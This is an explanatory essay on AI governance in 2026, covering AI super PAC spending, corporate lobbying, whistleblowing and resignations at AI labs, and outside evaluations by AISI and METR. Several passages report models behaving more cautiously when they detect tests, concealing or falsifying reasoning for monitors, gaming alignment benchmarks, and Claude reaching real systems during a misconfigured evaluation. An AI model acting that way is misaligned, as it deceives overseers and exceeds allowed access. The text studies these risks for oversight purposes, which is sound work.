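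The most expensive contest was a June primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, sought the Democratic nomination in a district where two-thirds of registered voters are Democrats. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent about $13 million for him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, and all the groups favouring regulation spent a total of $19 million, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote.

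The side that spent less on Bores got the result it wanted, but may not have caused it. Observers had expected Lasher to win. He had the support of the retiring congressman and $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The attacks may even have helped Bores, though the evidence for this comes from two sources that wanted him to win. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. In March, a poll for one of the groups supporting Bores had him at 20 percent, one point ahead of Lasher, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

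The money spent for Bores could also have lost him votes. Fortune (2026) reports that Lasher told voters Bores was complaining about one AI company's millions while keeping quiet about Anthropic's. One race is not enough to separate the effects of the attacks, the support, the publicity and Bloomberg's money. The vote also didn't settle whether New Yorkers want AI regulation, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centres.

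After the primaries, the AI groups became more cautious. Sledge's analysis of election records, published days before the November vote, found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest share of that spending, $4.8 million, supported Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans in close races lost regardless of which AI network backed them, which suggests that a bad year for their party mattered more than AI money.

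Win rates are especially misleading. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose methods the AI groups copied, advertised a win rate of about 92 percent. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Backing candidates who are sure to win produces a good record without changing any results, though it may still earn the winners' goodwill.

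The advertisements make it harder to read the election results as verdicts on AI, because they can persuade voters for reasons unrelated to AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

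Spending can also influence politicians who are not in the race. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly sending a signal to lawmakers who lead a push for AI regulation. In his account, Leading the Future was signalling that they can expect attacks if they act without the industry's input, and Public First that they can count on its support. Election results don't show whether legislators dropped bills out of fear. Comparing how many AI bills similar legislators introduced before and after the attacks on Bores would be a better test. At least one case counts against deterrence. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop an AI transparency bill. He criticised AI super PACs during his campaign for the state senate and won.

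### Why most companies stay out

The United States has roughly six million companies with employees. If only a tenth of them use AI, that makes 600,000 companies. Roughly 1,000 organisations lobby on AI, or about one for every 600 of those companies. The registers leave out very small lobbying efforts, but including them could hardly close the gap.

One explanation is that lobbying has high fixed costs. A lobbyist who charges $120,000 a year would cost a start-up with $2 million in sales 6 percent of its revenue, but a company with $20 billion only 0.0006 percent. In *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (2014), the economists William Kerr, William Lincoln and Prachi Mishra found that few listed American companies lobbied, that those that did were larger, and that over 90 percent of companies lobbying in one year did so again the next. When the rules on skilled foreign workers changed, the response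 came mainly from companies that already lobbied on other issues. This is what one would expect if starting to lobby is the expensive part, and it fits the way existing lobbyists have added AI to the issues they cover.

Oprysko reports that more than 100 organisations hired lobbyists for the first time in early 2026, and that a growing number of start-ups want a say in debates over data centres, copyright and AI safety.

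There is also some evidence that companies rely on trade associations. The associations of retailers, drug companies and hospitals each had between 28 and 31 AI lobbyists in 2025, about as many as Walmart or Nvidia. A small hospital that pays its association's fees is therefore represented, even if its staff don't follow AI legislation. The figures can't show whether its interests carry as much weight as those of the association's largest members.

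Among companies that use AI but don't lead its development, size seems to influence lobbying more than reliance on a supplier does. Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, had 51 AI lobbyists, and Netflix had 30, though neither is known mainly for developing advanced models. Smaller users, such as a dentist with a booking chatbot, may stay out partly because they assume their supplier will deal with the rules.

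The best survey evidence is indirect and concerns expertise. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 55 percent of large companies used AI in 2025, compared with 17 percent of small ones. Among companies that had considered AI and decided against it, the most common reason was a lack of relevant expertise. A company that lacks the expertise to judge whether to use AI is unlikely to have anyone who can assess a rule about it. In Bonomi's terms, large companies employ coordinators who combine law, technology and politics, while in a small firm the owner would have to do that work after hours.

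Eurostat asked companies about using AI, not about influencing policy, so its survey cannot rank these explanations. To do that, researchers would need to ask companies whether they knew about a proposed rule, whether they expected it to affect them, and who they thought represented them. The answers would also identify companies that stay out because the rule does not apply to them. California's SB 53, for example, places its main duties on large developers.

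### Capture or needed expertise

Campaign Legal Center argues that heavy spending drowns out the public and that companies tend to get the policies they paid for. Tanglis and O'Grady go further, saying the surge of lobbyists has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI. The imbalance they describe is real, but it does not show that lobbying caused Congress to do so little. Companies also hire lobbyists in response to bills that threaten them, and members have introduced at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. A charge of capture requires evidence that officials changed a decision to benefit companies at the public's expense.

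To write a workable safety rule, officials need to know which tests exist, how long they take and what they miss. Companies hold much of this knowledge, so an official who refused to meet them would probably write a rule that was impossible to follow or easy to evade. But they choose which facts to share, and an official without independent experts may not notice what the companies left out.

Companies' private access to the people drafting AI rules is easier to defend on practical questions than on questions of values. When the drafters of the EU code wanted to know whether an outside evaluator could test a model in a few weeks, developers had relevant experience. But whether discrimination belongs on the list of risks that every developer must assess is mostly a question of values, on which an AI company has no more authority than anyone else.

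Disagreement between companies gives officials some protection from weak arguments, because rivals have a reason to expose them. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) compared what companies told the White House about its AI plan. Older suppliers of business technology tended to present themselves as advocates of responsible AI. The leading AI labs, internet platforms and venture capital firms mostly wanted faster development with fewer rules, though Anthropic argued for safety. Political spending is also divided. By late June, groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, compared with $22 million from their opponents. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a nonprofit that campaigns for secure AI, therefore put it too strongly when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

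The companies also agree on some things. Anthropic and OpenAI belong to the same data centre association, and Carvão and colleagues found that the industry as a whole prefers minimal regulation. Where the large companies agree, officials need to look outside them for criticism.

A company that supports regulation can also benefit from it. Jack Schlossberg, another candidate in the Manhattan primary, called Bores's proposals "a dream come true" for tech companies because the proposals would give those companies too much control. He was attacking an opponent, but the concern is reasonable. A safety rule costs a company little if it already follows the rule, but may cost a smaller competitor a great deal. Small developers would be the most likely to point this out, so a regulator that hears only from companies with lobbyists could mistake a rule that protects the largest developers for one that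 protects the public.

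## Technical staff inside AI companies

The engineers who build an AI system usually learn about a problem in it before officials and journalists do, but each engineer sees only part of the system. In a large AI company, separate teams collect the data, train the model, test it, turn it into a product and deal with governments. This division of labour makes the work faster, but it also means that a release can be harmful even if every team did its work competently.

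### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Blaming whoever is in charge ignores how little that person may have known, and blaming everyone equally is too lenient on those who did the most harm. Thompson preferred to judge individuals by what they contributed and by whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. AI researchers often face a version of this excuse, that a rival company would do the same work.

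For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open source projects and universities before the release of ChatGPT. Many did not think that the questions in ethics guidelines were theirs to answer, or that they had the power to answer them. Modern software consists of modules that some people build and others combine, so the maker of a general-purpose component could say that harm depended on how customers used it, while someone further along the supply chain could say that the maker should have dealt with it. Companies also tended to leave ethical work to low-status staff.

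More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists with newer technology. For *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (2025), Agathe Balayn and colleagues interviewed 71 practitioners who build or use systems based on large language models. They found that people who know little about the rest of the supply chain, or have little power over it, may rely too much or too little on what others supply. This finding supports the point about divided knowledge more directly than the point about ethics. Neither study focuses on the companies that build the most advanced models.

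For those companies, the evidence is mostly personal testimony. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, recalled that the job at first felt much like other mathematical research, and that he seemed able to leave the philosophical and strategic questions to others. His account appears in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese summary of *New York Magazine*'s interviews with eight former employees of leading AI companies. Coxon also described colleagues who had accepted that the race between companies would happen anyway, and who kept their heads down and tried to make their own part safe. They seem to have placed responsibility with the race itself, which nobody in particular controls, whereas engineers in 2022 placed it with the next person in the supply chain.

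### How a concern gets lost

Suppose an engineer who tests models finds that in 6 of 200 test records, the model remarks that it is probably being tested and then behaves more cautiously than usual. If it does this often, safety tests will make the model look safer than it is. Even if nobody lies or breaks a rule, the engineer's concern has to pass through the company before anyone can delay the release.

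| Team | What it knows | How the concern can stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The model noticed some tests | The model passed, so the engineer records a curiosity |
| Training | Some training examples look like tests | The team removes them and the remarks stop, but nobody checks whether the behaviour did |
| Data | A supplier provided the examples | The team assumes that the supplier or the trainers checked them |
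| Product | The model passed, with a minor note | The launch date is fixed and nobody has the job of following up the note |
| Policy | The safety report needs a sentence about it | The sentence is true but too vague to alarm anyone |
| Leadership | The model passed all the required tests | No one has given the leaders a reason to ask more |

The concern passes between teams five times. If each handover has an 80 percent chance of keeping it intact, it reaches the leadership intact only 33 percent of the time. A second, independent route of the same length would raise the chance to 55 percent. Letting the evaluation engineer speak directly to someone who can delay the release would raise it to 80 percent, because there would be only one handover.

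The training team's fix is the most dangerous step in the table. It removes the visible sign of the problem, so the next test results will look better whether or not the model has changed. A concern can also stall because nobody yet understands it, as when OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until July.

AI companies need specialised teams because nobody could build these systems alone. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that specialisation becomes an asset when people specify precisely what each part is supposed to do. An evaluation team, for example, could state what its tests do not establish when it hands over the results. Thompson, in a later article on government failures, also looked at the people who design organisations. On that view, executives who build a company in which warnings get lost are partly responsible, even for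 warnings they never heard.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

An engineer whose warning has no effect can leave the company or try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more willing to try voice first, but it can also keep them quiet in the hope that things will improve.

Employees of an AI company usually raise concerns first with a manager or a safety team. According to 不懂经's summary of the *New York Magazine* interviews, former employees said that leaders listened attentively and promised changes but did not make them. Leaders may listen to a concern and reasonably reject it, and an employee who sees only part of the evidence may not be able to tell whether the rejection was reasonable.

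Staff who get no answer to their concerns can sign a public letter. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to provide anonymous ways of raising concerns, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed.

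The most effective letter from AI staff so far came after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. In it, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him, and he was back within five days. Many of these employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of staff shares was in doubt. The episode fits Hirschman's argument that voice is stronger when people can credibly threaten to leave. It also shows that staff can use their power for purposes other than safety.

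### What the law protects

Staff can also report to the authorities, and California's SB 53 protects some of them. A developer of frontier models may not punish a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee is protected even if mistaken, as long as they had reasonable cause for the belief. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

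The main limitation of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they apply only to "covered" employees, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In the invented case, the evaluation engineer would almost certainly qualify, but the product manager who saw the note probably would not. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, but a product manager who sees a serious danger that breaks no law could be protected by neither law. SB 53 also does not add protection for going to the press or posting on social media.

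The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office has had a channel for anonymous reports since November 2025. The directive protects former staff and contractors as well as employees. It protects people who go public only under certain conditions, such as when the authorities failed to act or the danger is imminent. These protections are of limited use to an engineer in San Francisco who is dismissed by an American employer.

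In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to extend protection nationally. The bill would cover reports of AI dangers as well as violations of law. Covering dangers matters because many of the warnings from AI staff in 2026 described legal conduct.

### Confidentiality and the cost of leaving

AI staff sign confidentiality agreements, which protect secrets such as training methods. A non-disparagement agreement forbids even criticism that reveals no secrets. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign such an agreement or risk losing shares they had already earned. After the news site Vox reported this, OpenAI dropped the practice and released former staff from the terms. The interviews from October 2026 still mention companies tying earned shares to such promises, but 不懂经 does not name a company or a year.

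Even an ordinary confidentiality agreement leaves a lot of room for dispute. In early October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three employees, reportedly safety researchers, for mishandling sensitive information. It said they had bypassed established procedures and damaged the trust its work depends on. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as the company's chief futurist in July, agreed that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret. But he argued that judging whether the dismissals were justified depended crucially on what kind of information was involved, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). OpenAI has not given outsiders enough detail to judge. Colleagues who can't tell what the three did may become more careful about sharing even what they are allowed to share.

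Leaving can also be very expensive. AI companies pay much of a researcher's income in shares that vest, or become hers, over time. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. A foreign engineer on an H-1B visa, the usual American visa for skilled workers, normally has 60 days after her job ends to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. And because only a few companies build advanced AI, a researcher who publicly criticises one of them may find that the others won't hire her.

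These costs affect who speaks. People who vested years ago can afford to leave, while a recent hire on a visa with a family to support may have seen just as much and say nothing. When OpenAI's David Robinson resigned, some commenters online demanded that people who quit AI companies for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they had held and sold. The demand is fair, since money can affect what people say in either direction, but it means that the employees who can afford to resign are suspected of having waited until they were rich.

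### The resignations of autumn 2026

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, which he accused of racing towards AI that improves itself. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. US senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Public attention to AI risk surged in the following days. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that calls for a slowdown by the companies' own chief executives also contributed.

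Coxon's claim was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also thought that people inside were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China. His claim was therefore a forecast, and the shares he gave up show only that he believed it. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he kept some financial interest in the industry.

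Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon and stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...". His reply is an unusually strong case of voice, because he had a senior post to lose and spoke under his own name. It also suggests that Anthropic tolerates at least some public criticism from senior staff.

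Robinson gave more specific reasons for resigning from OpenAI in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He had spent three and a half years at the company and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of its current safety framework. He wrote that OpenAI had thrived by releasing products, finding problems and then improving its safeguards, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures". In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and several layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

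OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. In the same week it shelved the launch of a new version of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests. That decision counts against the idea that the company always puts a launch first, but it does not fully answer Robinson's complaint, which was about how much care went into the work before a problem appeared. An important difference between nuclear plants and AI laboratories is that engineers understand how a reactor can fail much better than anyone understands how a new model can.

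On 24 November, Axios published the broadest report of employees' fears, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources described the companies' internal debates. According to them, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult to control in tests. Some of these models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

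The report's two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but few for two companies with thousands of employees, and worried people are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. The report is therefore good evidence of a serious dispute, but weak evidence of how many employees are on each side. An outside body could find that out quite cheaply with an anonymous survey, if the companies allowed it.

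An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work. It also raised an objection to one proposed solution, using the strongest models only inside the companies: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Such a model can still escape a test environment or sabotage research. Customers and independent researchers would no longer come across its faults, so the company's employees would be almost the only people who could notice them.

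### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

In October, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work helped to create modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to researchers at the leading companies. The letter argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with their employer's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio admits that he once told himself catastrophic risks were remote so that he could continue the research he loved. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI that is safe by design, and says that it lacks time and people. He wants the researchers' help, so he has an interest in persuading them to leave, though not a particularly selfish one.

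Bengio grants that employees who stay have far more information and resources than the public. The other main argument for staying is that somebody less careful would take the job. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for the evaluation group METR shortly before Coxon resigned. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped between taking part in enormous harm and being replaced by less conscientious people.

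Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* gives reasons both for staying in an organisation and for leaving it. He observed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so an organisation loses the strong critics it needs. But he also described how American officials who opposed the Vietnam War stayed in government and became tolerated dissenters, whose objections everyone expected and discounted. An engineer who stays at an AI company can likewise believe for years that she is about to have some influence.

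The effect of a departure depends on the person's job. Losing a pretraining researcher like Coxon, who makes models more capable, may slow a company's progress a little. If the company loses someone like Robinson, who checks and explains the risks, the next model may come out just as soon but with a worse safety report. Bengio's advice is therefore more convincing for people who build capabilities than for those who test them, although he addresses it to anyone who puts safety first. A safety researcher who is considering staying could ask herself what she has changed in the past year and what evidence would persuade her to leave.

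Staff also have more leverage when they act together. A company can replace one researcher, but it would struggle to replace a few hundred at once, as OpenAI's board discovered in 2023. This is another collective action problem, and staff could get around it by each promising to leave, or to refuse a particular task, only if enough others promise the same.

Staff who leave a company can still take part in oversight. Benton hopes to show at METR that independent checks are possible, because he doubts that the public will support restraint while it cannot see what the companies are doing. Other former employees have founded independent auditing bodies such as AVERI. Former employees' knowledge of how the companies work is valuable but goes out of date quickly.

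### What staff know when AI writes the code

Both arguments assume that people inside the companies understand what they are building. That is changing because AI now does much of the work. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. Code output per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level.

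Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024 and a careful reviewer can read 400 lines an hour. Checking a day's work would have taken 15 minutes. At 45 times the output, it would take more than 11 hours, longer than a working day. Engineers would then have to read less carefully, check only samples or rely on another AI system.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe the danger as an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap. People who no longer write routine code have more time for checking, and AI agents leave detailed logs that are easier to audit than a human's work. A company can also monitor an AI agent continuously, which employees would not accept. But automation could also widen the gap, because AI produces more work that needs checking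 and people lose the detailed knowledge that lets them spot a mistake. A company may also use the time saved to build more capable models rather than for oversight.

On the optimistic view, engineers gain a broader picture. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. Many said they could now do work outside their speciality. An engineer who directs AI agents across data, training and testing might notice the connection that every team missed in the invented case. She would be closer to what Bonomi calls a coordinator, unless AI takes over the coordinating too.

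Some of the same employees worried about losing the skills they need to check Claude's work. An experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), supports this concern. They had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, the group with AI scored 50 percent and the other group 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill reviewers need. Engineers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who only had it write the code.

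The participants were learning something new, so the experiment does not show that experienced engineers forget what they know. The nearest evidence on that comes from a study of experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). When working without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of examinations before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22 percent afterwards. Other things may also have changed at the clinics, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

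Broad knowledge and detailed knowledge help engineers find different faults. Breadth helps an engineer see that two teams have each left a problem to the other. It won't help her much if the error is inside a component she has never read and the AI's summary describes everything as working. The logs can partly substitute for detailed knowledge, but only if they are accurate, and the sources in the November Axios report say the most advanced models sometimes disguise their reasoning. For now, the loss of detailed knowledge looks like the more serious effect, because an engineer needs some detailed knowledge to judge whether the broad picture she gets from AI is accurate.

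Companies could test this themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies review how well past oversight worked, record how researchers spend their time and count the cases in which AI systems subverted the research. A company could also plant known errors in AI-written code, see how many its reviewers find and repeat the test every few months.

Automation may also weaken the staff's bargaining power. Chan and colleagues warn that if companies need far fewer researchers, decisions about dangerous systems could be left to a handful of people with few checks on them. Fewer employees would be in a position to notice or report a problem. Threats to resign would also be less effective, because a company whose research is mostly automated might manage without its staff, which OpenAI could not do in 2023.

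## Outside experts who test, review and advise

If fewer people inside AI companies understand what the models are doing, more depends on outside experts. Some test models, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and private firms such as Irregular. Others, above all the Berkeley nonprofit METR, review the arguments a company makes about its own safety. A third group summarises research for governments, mainly through the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, and a scientific panel at the United Nations.

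| | Testing models | Reviewing a company's safety claims | Summarising evidence for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Security specialists, machine learning engineers | A small number of specialists in evaluating AI | Mainly academics, chosen through governments or the UN |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or the developer | Mainly donors, though developers supply free use of models | Governments and the UN |
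| Access | Models before release, if the developer agrees | Unpublished reports and, since autumn 2026, internal records | Mostly published research |
| What they can change | What governments and defenders prepare for | What readers believe about a company's claims | What governments accept as established |

None of these bodies can block a release.

### How a government tests a model

AISI, founded in 2023, studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In November 2026 it spent four days testing a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no weak spot for models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra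 and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, broke in during every run they completed, while an older OpenAI model always failed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off during the test. This is the right way to find out what a model could do for someone who got round them, but it does not show what an ordinary user can do. The test network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, so a well-run company would probably be harder to break into.

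OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "critical" for cyber capability when it launched the model in mid-November. AISI published its test results on 1 December, about two weeks later, and said they supported the rating. The public therefore got independent confirmation only after the model was on sale, though AISI may have influenced OpenAI's safeguards in private before then. The visible effect was on defenders, as the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

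Good tests also stop being useful quickly, because once the best models always pass, a test can no longer show whether the next model is more dangerous. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected this test to hold "for a lot longer".

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It has also tested Chinese models, which it can do without permission because anyone can download their weights. The private tester Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on its own hacking tasks and measured a sharp rise in ability (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). When two testers use different tasks and get similar results, the finding depends less on the quirks of either test.

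Outside testers also make mistakes, some of them dangerous. The four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems all happened in evaluations built by one outside partner. Anthropic found that the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

### METR's October 2026 review

Tests measure what a model can do, but companies use long written arguments to address the broader question of whether it is safe to use. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, is 186 pages long. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company used the report to raise its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing goals their makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low".

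Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that runs through all their behaviour. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, the report argues, safeguards would probably limit the harm in most cases. The report also lists ways in which Anthropic could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than it believes.

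In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after the company's comments and kept all its conclusions.

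METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. But it thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason for the agreement matters because a conclusion that depends on a model's limited ability has to be checked again with every more capable model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance that a model is misaligned, a 1 percent chance that a misaligned model is able to cause a catastrophe, and a 50 percent chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. The overall risk is 0.05 percent. If a later model differs only in having a 50 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe,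 the risk is 2.5 percent, or fifty times as high.

Any company will find it hard to rule out misalignment, because a model that has learned to do well on safety tests can look the same as a safe one. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that training may have taught the models to game them. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to talk about "auditing" safety claims, since an audit needs claims precise enough to check.

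The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers how the examples had affected its opinion, but readers still could not judge them for themselves.

Even an unredacted report contains only what the company has noticed. In the same document, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap that it had previously missed in one of its automated filters against chemical and biological misuse. Nobody could have found that gap by reading the company's earlier reports.

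METR had been just as critical in its May review of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, which had too small a sample and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. This is a good reason to have reviewers who can also run tests.

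### More access and more redactions

Five days before METR published its October review, Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises a METR team "employee-like access" and names the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company cannot veto what METR publishes. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), it can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

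METR's next assessment, in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR drew on extensive internal data, but the redaction terms were broader than before. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be useful to the competitors that a safety reviewer would least want to help.

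METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported this finding alongside the chief executive's calls for a slowdown. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold by then.

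The public and private reports differed subtly. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private one, it put the most likely speed-up at slightly under a factor of two and allowed that the real figure might be above that. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its estimate, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) relays the suggestion that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

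More access let METR reach a better-informed conclusion, but one that readers were less able to check. Cotra had warned in September that nobody can develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on the private judgement of a few evaluators. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This may be the best available compromise, since it at least lets readers see how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust.

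### Scientific panels and who sits on them

Most governments have no equivalent of AISI and depend on summaries by others. One such summary, the International AI Safety Report, grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and several international organisations nominated its advisory panel. AISI provides the secretariat. The report describes capabilities, risks and safeguards, but avoids recommending policies.

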